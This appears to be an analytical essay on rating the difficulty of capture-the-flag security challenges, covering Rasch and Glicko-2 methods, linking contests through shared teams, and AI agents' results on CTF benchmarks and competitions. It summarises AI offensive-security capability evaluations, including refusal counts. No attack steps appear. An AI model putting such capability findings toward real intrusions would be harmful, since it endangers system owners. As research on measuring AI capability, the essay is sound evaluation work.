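Suppose half the teams in a student contest solve one challenge, and half the teams in an elite contest solve another. If an analyst fits the Rasch model to each contest separately and sets the average team's ability to 0 in each, both challenges get a difficulty of about 0, although the elite one is presumably harder.

Some teams played in both contests. Their average ability is 1.5 on the student scale and −0.5 on the elite scale. If they were equally good both times, these two numbers represent the same ability, so the analyst adds 2 to every ability and difficulty on the elite scale. The elite challenge now has a difficulty of 2. An average student team has about a 12% chance of solving it, from 1 ÷ (1 + e^2). An average elite team has about an 88% chance of solving the student challenge.

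The answer changes if the shared teams sent weaker line-ups to one contest, for example because they treated the student contest as practice for their newest members.

| Shared teams' line-ups | Average on student scale | Average on elite scale | Added to elite difficulties | Average student team's chance of solving the elite challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength at both | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 12% |
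| Weaker at the student contest | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 27% |
| Weaker at the elite contest | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 5% |

The scoreboards alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, which would affect every elite challenge by the same amount.

Having few shared teams is another risk. Suppose only four teams played in both contests, and the gaps between their abilities on the two scales are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The average is still 2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 4, so the average student team's chance of solving the elite challenge could be anywhere from 2% to 50%.

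Organisers could instead link two contests by using some of the same challenges in both. In the invented example near the beginning, 8% of students solved each of two challenges, while 85% of professional teams solved the web challenge and 15% solved the cryptography one. If the teams within each field were equally able, the professionals would be 4.2 units above the students based on the web challenge, but only 0.7 units above based on the cryptography challenge. Averaging the two differences would give a conversion that was wrong for both challenges. Players also publish solutions after a contest, so a reused challenge may be much easier the second time.

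### Ratings from the 2016 scoreboards

The team ratings that niklasb calculated from the 2016 CTFtime scoreboards may be the closest thing to a link between human CTFs. They use Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo ratings used in chess. In these systems, beating a highly rated opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a weak one. Forišek explains in *Using Item Response Theory to Rate (not only) Programmers* (2009) that Glicko added a measure of how uncertain each rating is, and Glicko-2 added a measure of how consistently each player performs.

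Glickman designed the system for contests between two players, so niklasb used a version adapted for contests among many. But the same team may still send far more players to one event than to another, so niklasb suggests counting only the top 20 teams at each event, assuming that they were trying to do well. A team that finishes 60th then loses no rating points, whether it is a strong team that sent only two players or one that sent everybody and found the challenges too hard.

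This rule makes sense for ranking the best teams, but it removes most of the data that could connect beginners with experts. At an event with 500 teams, 480 have no effect on the ratings.

A second correction reduces every loss to 70% of its normal size, so a team that would have lost 50 rating points loses 35. This softens the effect of a few bad events, but it also makes ratings drift upwards, as niklasb acknowledges. The program processes events in order of ID number, not date. Each event updates the ratings left by the one before, so a different order could give somewhat different results.

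Glicko-2 rates teams, not challenges. Rating challenges would still require combining the team ratings with records of which teams solved which challenges. If teams rated around 1800 solved a challenge half the time, the challenge could get a rating of 1800, much as Codeforces rates its problems.

Forišek did something similar for programming contests, estimating contestants' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model. It allows for an occasional task that better contestants are slightly *less* likely to solve. Forišek warns that if many tasks turn out that way, the ability being estimated probably has nothing to do with the results.

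There seems to be no published study of this kind on people solving CTF challenges. The nearest ones analyse written tests that don't require students to break into anything. Poulsen, Herman and colleagues evaluated the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, which tests what students understand after an introductory course. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment*, by Herman, Huang and colleagues, does the same for a more advanced test that 193 students took at seven colleges and universities.

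The Rasch model's data requirements don't explain the shortage, because the model uses only right-or-wrong results. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (2023) notes that analysis of data from CTF platforms often goes no further than scoring learners as right or wrong. This is a limitation for a teacher who wants to know where a student got stuck, but not for fitting a Rasch model. The model does, however, need data that distinguish a team that failed a challenge from one that never opened it. Many scoreboards show only solves, and counting every blank as a failure makes unpopular challenges look harder than they are.

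### One team name, many solvers

Linking works only if the shared teams have about the same ability in both contests. CTF teams change too much for us to assume this. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that some notable events don't limit team size. Teams also merge, as picoCTF's top two planned to do in 2013, and a merged team isn't the same competitor as either original team.

Adding players can matter as much as moving to a different level of competition. Suppose each player has a 20% chance of solving a challenge, independently of the others. The chance that at least one player in a team of five succeeds is then 67%. On the Rasch scale, the four extra players add 2.1 units, slightly more than the difference between the student and elite contests in the example.

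Teams also divide the work by specialism, so a single number can't fully capture their members' different skills. *Battle Ground* (2023), which analyses people playing on Hack The Box, points out that someone excellent at binary exploitation may not be skilled at social engineering (tricking people). If several shared teams enter the elite contest without their best cryptographers, its cryptography challenges will look harder than they are, while its web challenges may be unaffected. Analysts could link each category separately, but they would need enough shared teams in every category.

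Shared teams are hardest to find between the easiest and hardest contests. Few teams play in both picoCTF and the DEF CON final, and those that could are likely to solve nearly everything in the first and little in the second. As with EUROCONTROL's perfect scorers, their results would be little help in estimating how far apart the two contests are in difficulty.

Contests of intermediate difficulty could link easier contests to harder ones. CTFtime (2024) lists 1,160 teams at AmateursCTF, whose organizers aimed its problems at high school students but promised some that involved attacking the kernel, the core of an operating system. It also served as a junior qualifier for DiceCTF. Some teams might therefore link picoCTF to AmateursCTF, and others might link AmateursCTF to DiceCTF. But each link adds error. Two independent links, each as uncertain as the one with four shared teams, would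 have a combined standard error about 40% larger than that of either link alone.

The chain would also have to end at DEF CON's qualifier, not its final. Forišek assumes that contestants don't directly affect each other's performance, which is reasonable for a jeopardy contest, but the services in an attack-defence final have no fixed difficulty to put on the scale. Glicko-2 can still rate the finalists because it compares them with each other.

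### AI models as the shared solvers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using AI models as the shared solvers. They can run the same model on both school and professional challenges, with the same tools and number of attempts, and make it try every challenge.

Petrov and Volkov tested AI agents in two March 2025 contests, and three of the agents played in both, which allows a rough link between the contests. One of the three, CAI, solved 19 challenges and missed one in AI vs. Humans, for odds of 19 to 1. At Cyber Apocalypse, it solved 20 and missed 42. If the challenges within each contest were equally hard, the difference between the natural logarithms of those odds would be the difference in difficulty between the contests, in Rasch units.

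| Agent | Solved in AI vs. Humans | Solved in Cyber Apocalypse | How much harder Cyber Apocalypse appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 | 3.7 units |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 | 4.2 units |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 | 5.4 units |

All three results suggest that Cyber Apocalypse was much harder for AI agents, but the largest estimate implies odds more than five times worse than the smallest does. Two of the estimates depend heavily on a single unsolved challenge. If CAI had solved all 20 challenges in the first contest, it would have had no finite ability estimate there.

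Agents can change between events, as human teams do. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) treats CAI's results in the two contests as evidence of "rapid capability evolution". If CAI did improve in the week between them, the table understates how much harder the second contest was. But we can't tell from the number of solves whether CAI improved unless we already know how the contests compare in difficulty. At a later event, the Dragos OT CTF, CAI was the first competitor to reach 10,000 points but didn't compete in the last 24 of the 48 hours, so its final score would be a poor measure of its ability.

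*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger attempt. It puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, on one scale. It uses 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so many benchmarks are connected only through chains of models. The formula is like the Rasch model but has a separate slope for each benchmark. Cybench was the only CTF benchmark included. The research group Epoch AI has since expanded the scale, and its *Included benchmarks* lists 59, among them Cybench and ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known browser flaws.

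In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* applied a version of the method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. These include Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's professional-level CTF tasks and all four of the AI Security Institute's expertise tiers, with each tier treated as a separate benchmark. Epoch AI wanted to know how far Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of earlier models, but the same calculation also gives each benchmark a difficulty, so it could compare "expert" with "professional-level" tasks without relying on the labels. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a later version that adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set.

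Such a comparison would apply only to whole collections, and Cybench's tasks vary enormously in difficulty. Even if the institute's expert tier were harder than Cybench on average, a particular expert task could still be easier than Cybench's hardest one.

The scoring rules also differ. OpenAI counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, while the scores for Cybench and the institute's tiers are averages over single attempts. For a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, the two rules give results about three Rasch units apart on the same task, so OpenAI's tasks will look easier than they would if scored on single attempts.

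*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) linked individual tasks through models that had attempted tasks from more than one source. It combined results from Cybench with those from METR's 170 software and research tasks and three other benchmarks. The data covered 51% of the possible combinations of model and task. Randomly removing 70% of those results hardly changed the order of the tasks by difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order).

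They then used METR's human working times to convert difficulty into minutes. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. For Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and double the recorded first-solve times.

This is encouraging evidence that AI models can link CTF tasks to other tasks, though the range from half to double is wide and the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation. The close match is also a little suspicious, because METR's times are for a person with relevant knowledge, while Cybench's are for the fastest team in a competition. Good predictions should therefore usually have been longer than the recorded times. Perhaps CTF tasks are unusually easy for the models given how long they take people, and this shortened the predictions enough to hide the difference.

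Liu and colleagues also left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because they couldn't estimate the difficulty of those tasks reliably. Unsolved tasks are a common problem at the top of the scale. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports a Rasch analysis of AI agents on 250 defensive security tasks. It estimates that the strongest agent has less than a 50% chance of success on each of 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78). A Rasch model can estimate a task's difficulty well only if some agents solve it and others fail.

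Even a perfect link between AI benchmarks wouldn't show which tasks suit a university student, because no students would be on the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes an attempt to add people to general AI benchmarks, from average adults to committees of experts. Only 6% of the test-taker and benchmark pairs had scores. The researchers had to assume that experts were at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and 4 of their 10 runs still placed the human groups differently from the other 6. They also measured four separate skills instead of using a single scale, partly because people and AI models often find different benchmarks hard.

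## Do the labels hold when AI systems play?

Difficulty labels made for people predict AI results fairly well on average. Across a few dozen challenges, AI systems usually solve more of the easy ones than the hard ones. The labels are much worse at predicting whether an AI system will solve a particular challenge. They have also become worse at predicting what contestants will solve, now that so many contestants use AI.

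### Same human record, different AI results

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve AI models on 70 challenges from Crucible, a platform where players attack AI systems. The models received the same instructions and starter code as human players. Most models had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt.

Crucible's labels put the challenges in the right order for the models as a group. On average, the models succeeded in 31.7% of attempts at easy challenges, 10.7% at medium ones and 1.8% at hard ones. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 65.1%, 31.7% and 14.0%, respectively.

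Individual challenges were much less predictable.

| Challenge | Human users who solved it | Models that solved it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| puppeteer2 | 76 of 83 (92%) | 10 |
| canadianeh | 10 of 26 (38%) | 7 |
| popcorn | 10 of 26 (38%) | 0 |
| extractor | 212 of 768 (28%) | 1 |
| fragile | 38 of 402 (9%) | 3 |
| turtle | 4 of 69 (6%) | 3 |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 0 |

The challenges Canadianeh and popcorn have identical human records, but seven models solved Canadianeh and none solved popcorn. Turtle and brig1 differ in the same way. Human solve rates matched model results more closely on the very easy challenges. In the published comparison, 80% or more of human users had solved four of the challenges, and at least nine models solved each of those four.

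Turtle is the most surprising result. Three models solved it in under 19 minutes, and one of them, a Llama 4 model that solved only seven of the 70 challenges, took about 20 seconds. But each succeeded only once in ten attempts. Across all twelve models, about 3 in 115 attempts succeeded, or less than 3%. A single attempt by a model was therefore less likely to succeed than a human user was, although human users could keep trying for as long as they liked.

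The average human solve time for the turtle challenge was 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days. Even a challenge that 82% of users solved had an average of 41.6 hours. These times presumably include hours when people slept, went to work or forgot about the challenge. Dawson and colleagues say that models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges, but this seems to compare a model's working time with a person's calendar time.

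### Cybench, easy to hard

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides Cybench's 40 tasks into easy, medium and hard, based on how quickly people solved them in competition. The report's percentages imply 14 easy tasks, 18 medium ones and 8 hard ones. Meta tested four downloadable models, giving each ten attempts per task of up to 15 minutes each, with only basic command-line and Python tools. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

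| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.9% (6 tasks) | 0% (0) | 12.5% (1) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57.1% (8) | 5.6% (1) | 12.5% (1) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.3% (9) | 11.1% (2) | 0% (0) |
| Code World Model | 50.0% (7) | 11.1% (2) | 12.5% (1) |

Three of the four models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. Meta says the labels "do not always reflect AI model performance" and that some hard tasks may suit a model better than some medium ones. That is plausible, but a difference of 12.5 percentage points in the table is only one task. The difference between easy tasks and the rest is much better supported, since easy tasks account for 30 of the 38 solves.

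Stronger models have made these levels much less useful. In 2024, no model solved a Cybench task without help if the first human team had needed more than 11 minutes. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 was succeeding in 94.1% of its attempts at 39 of the tasks, according to *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026). It had three attempts at each task, similar basic tools and a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. To score that highly, it must have solved most of the hard tasks too.

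GPT-5.5 refused in 7 of its 117 attempts, which accounts for nearly all its failures, so it might have done even better without refusals. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 9.4% because it refused 106 times. It solved the task in all 11 of its other attempts. Refusals make these scores misleading as measures of Cybench's difficulty. Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models of 2026, scored 0% because it refused every time, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model that never refused, scored 86.4%.

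The budget also affected the score. DeepSeek v4 Flash would have scored 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt instead of $2.10, so about a tenth of its attempts succeeded only with the higher limit.

### One company's models, from picoCTF to DEF CON

Anthropic entered Claude in seven security competitions in the first half of 2025. Five of them were CTFs.

| Contest | Challenges solved | Place |
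|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 teams |
| Hack The Box's AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF | 0 | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier | 0 | Not given |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

The contests' reputations predicted Claude's results well. Claude did well in the contest for high school students and solved nothing in the two most prestigious ones. Its 95% solve rate at Hack The Box is less impressive than it looks, because the organisers had chosen challenges that AI agents could attempt. Still, the one challenge it missed there was the one that the fewest human teams solved (about 14%).

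Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams. A score of zero doesn't show whether Claude was close to solving several challenges or nowhere near solving any.

The help and tools Claude had varied by contest. Claude progressed most slowly in the part of picoCTF where a researcher copied the challenges into a chat window by hand. It did much better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. In AI vs. Humans, several copies of Claude worked in parallel without help, but the researcher started them 32 minutes late. In Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days.

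The other two competitions were rounds of a collegiate contest in which students defend a network against professional attackers. In the regional round, Claude came sixth of nine against students, even though they also had to defend physical devices such as security cameras and it didn't. Anthropic had already described Claude, in an account of its own safety testing, as rising from the level of a high schooler to that of an undergraduate in CTFs within a year. Claude also had a problem that nobody could have predicted from a difficulty label for students. One server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in, and the animation filled up Claude's working memory, repeatedly pushing out the task of logging in.

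A year later, Anthropic's agents still hadn't overtaken the students. They finished seventh of 11 in a collegiate defence contest, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Anthropic used as many as 32 agents, with little help from its staff, against teams of eight students. "Undergraduate level" may have fairly described Claude's puzzle-solving, but it didn't describe how well Claude could defend a network.

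The 2026 results from elite CTFs are mixed. At the finals of CODEGATE, a leading South Korean contest, the AI entrant came 18th in the general division, according to 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. The winners apparently owed their win to combining several AI models, so the AI entrant lost to people who were also using AI. In April, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) said that AI couldn't solve most challenges by itself at harder contests such as hxp and DEF CON.

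There seems to be no published score for an AI system competing by itself in the 2026 DEF CON qualifier or final. The qualifier's organisers allowed players to use AI but not to have it solve a challenge outright, so an autonomous entry would have broken the rules.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick study, reports that AI solved every DiceCTF challenge about attacking compiled programs except the hardest, a Linux kernel problem. DiceCTF had no AI policy, and its qualifying round has the same event weight as the 2025 DEF CON finals. The account comes from one of the researchers, an experienced player of this type of challenge, and the study gives no solve counts. If the account is right, a contest's high standing no longer means that its challenges are beyond AI.

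### What an AI system finds hard

Some mismatches between human and AI difficulty come from differences between subjects. In November 2025, Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest gave the same 36 challenges to 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents with human oversight. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* shows that the AI-assisted teams solved 42.6% of the Very Easy challenges and 20.1% of the Easy ones, compared with 19.1% and 5.9% for human-only teams. Both groups solved a larger share of the Very Easy challenges, so the order of these two labels held for both.

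But the AI-assisted teams' advantage varied greatly by subject. On average, their solve rate was 1.68 times the human-only rate in forensics and 5.15 times in secure coding. At those ratios, a challenge solved by 10% of human-only teams would be solved by about 17% of AI-assisted teams in forensics and about 50% in secure coding. A single conversion from human solve rates to AI ones would be badly wrong for at least one of these subjects. Teams also chose which group to enter, so some of the advantage may have come from stronger players choosing to use AI.

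*Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an autonomous agent that captured 38 of the contest's 45 flags (some of the 36 challenges had several). The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The agent solved a Hard coding challenge but missed an Easy web challenge that other teams' agents solved. Three challenges had no solves from AI entrants, and one of those was labelled Medium. The missed Easy challenge may have been bad luck, and 0ca was also trying to limit spending. Even so, the agent's ability to solve Hard challenges did not mean it would solve all the Easy ones.

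Published solutions help explain why some subjects that are hard for people are easy for AI systems. Macaulay and colleagues note that common challenge types have many written solutions, which models learn from in training. They also found models unexpectedly good at attacking web browsers, which is among the hardest things human players do. Browsers attract a great deal of security research, which makes them harder to attack but also well documented, because much of the research is public. Cybench's tasks also come from contests with published solutions, so newer models may have seen some of the answers.

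Models can also do poorly on easy challenges that depart from familiar patterns. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten vulnerable machines of low to moderate difficulty. It gave partial credit for intermediate steps because no model had taken full control of any machine in early tests. The best model completed an average of 35% of the steps, and models did worst where they had to find something in an unusual way. Similarly, none of Meta's four models took over any of ten Hack The Box machines, even though Meta told them what types of flaw were present and supplied the answer whenever they failed a step.

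Differences between the models tested may partly explain the gap between these results and GPT-5.5's 94.1% on "professional-level" tasks. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models above a certain price, and Meta tested only open ones. Machines also require a longer chain of steps than most Cybench tasks. Like "hard for people," the label "hard for AI" is incomplete unless it specifies which AI, with what tools and budget.

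A low success rate is less of an obstacle when attempts are cheap, because a team needs only one success to get the flag. GPT-5.5's attempts at Cybench tasks cost an average of 36 cents each. If an attempt at turtle cost the same and succeeded one time in ten, a solution would cost about $3.60 on average.

### When "hard" takes five minutes

Contestants now use AI, which affects every difficulty label based on their results. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares the March 2026 picoCTF contest with the previous five.

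| Measure | 2021–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the field that solved a hard challenge, on average | 5–7% | Over 18% |
| Median time to first solve of hard challenges | 40–340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71–92% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,000–5,150 | 0 |

The change extended beyond the best teams. Half of the US middle and high school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about one in five the year before.

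A rise in the solve rate from 6% to 18% is a shift of about 1.2 units on the Rasch scale. picoCTF's organisers write new challenges each year, so some of the rise may have come from easier challenges rather than stronger or AI-assisted teams.

Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most likely main cause, although they couldn't see which tools players used for each solve. They did find some direct signs of automation, including wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type them. Among players who returned for a second contest, 84% improved their ranking relative to the field before AI tools were widely available, compared with 41% after 2023. This drop is consistent with the rest of the field improving, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement was skill.

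Whatever the cause, a "hard" label in picoCTF 2026 predicts a different solve rate than it did in 2023. The label also means little across contests. Before 2026, hard picoCTF challenges had about the same solve rate as NeuroGrid's Easy challenges had among human-only teams, though the two contests had very different players.

Teams are also solving challenges earlier in Hack The Box's annual contest for companies. The median solve came 26 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026). Two teams solved everything in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. Pogorelec warns that the challenges, the teams and their preparation also changed, so nobody can say how much of this was due to AI. Accounts registered as AI agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags in 2026, so they can't have caused most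 of the change by themselves, but players may also have used AI from their ordinary accounts.

When the leading teams all solve everything, speed decides the ranking, as it did for picoCTF's top 50 teams in 2026, which all had the same score. Include Security describes a winning team that ran several AI models in parallel, with another model passing useful discoveries between them, and concludes that beating such a team takes more agents, better agents and more money. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI at a single event in October 2025. First solve times from contests like these partly reflect the winner's budget, so they can't be compared with Cybench's times, which are from 2024 or earlier.

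### Looking for challenges that AI can't solve

Macaulay and colleagues also try to identify which challenges still need a person. Their best-known example is Insomni'hack, where the top team used AI and solved 27 of the 30 challenges. One of the other three involved about eight gigabytes of data, which organisers had to hand out physically and the AI tools couldn't take in. Another was a video game on a real console. The third, Socializer, required players to trick the organisers in person. A person might find any of these easy. AI couldn't solve them because it couldn't access the problem, and that has little to do with the kind of difficulty an easy-to-hard label describes.

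The researchers make broader claims about other subjects, saying that AI still fails at advanced cryptography, flaws peculiar to one application's logic and the hardest kernel problems. They base this on their own play, observation of contests and published tests, and call it a snapshot. The cryptography claim is the least reliable. They explain it by saying that language models can't produce genuinely new mathematical reasoning, which is no longer true, and they don't count the challenges that models tried and failed.

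A later result also weakens the idea that messy, live systems are safe from automation. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (December 2026) that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built. This doesn't show that they could solve DiceCTF's kernel problem, and it is irrelevant to a challenge that requires talking to the organisers. But a list of AI's limits from July needs to be checked against newer models before it is used in December.

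Some organisers are designing challenges that AI can't solve. This may work for a season or two, until players publish their solutions and new models learn from them. A label such as "AI-resistant" would therefore go out of date even faster than "hard".

Others control who or what can play. EPFL, the Swiss university behind LakeCTF, banned AI from the contest's final, where 80 participants competed in person. The ban also covered search engines and autocomplete in text editors, according to Macaulay and colleagues. A solve rate from that final probably describes human players. Organisers of online contests can't watch players in the same way, but RitzSec's organisers tried to enforce their limits on AI by asking teams competing for prizes to explain their solutions in writing, interviewing the top teams about the hardest challenges and banning about a hundred teams.

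The organisers of iCTF, a contest for high school and undergraduate teams, instead added challenges about AI agents (UCSB, *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026*, 2026). Grey CTF openly encouraged players to use AI. A challenge that 20% of teams solve at Grey CTF could be much harder for an unaided person than one that 20% solve at LakeCTF.

The DEF CON qualifier asked players to declare whether their work was "no-AI", "low-AI" or "human-led", which could in principle give each challenge a separate solve rate for each group. Those rates would depend on players' honesty and on who chose to compete without AI. KalmarCTF had a separate scoreboard for players who didn't use AI but offered no prizes on it, so its results describe only people willing to give up both AI and a chance at a prize.
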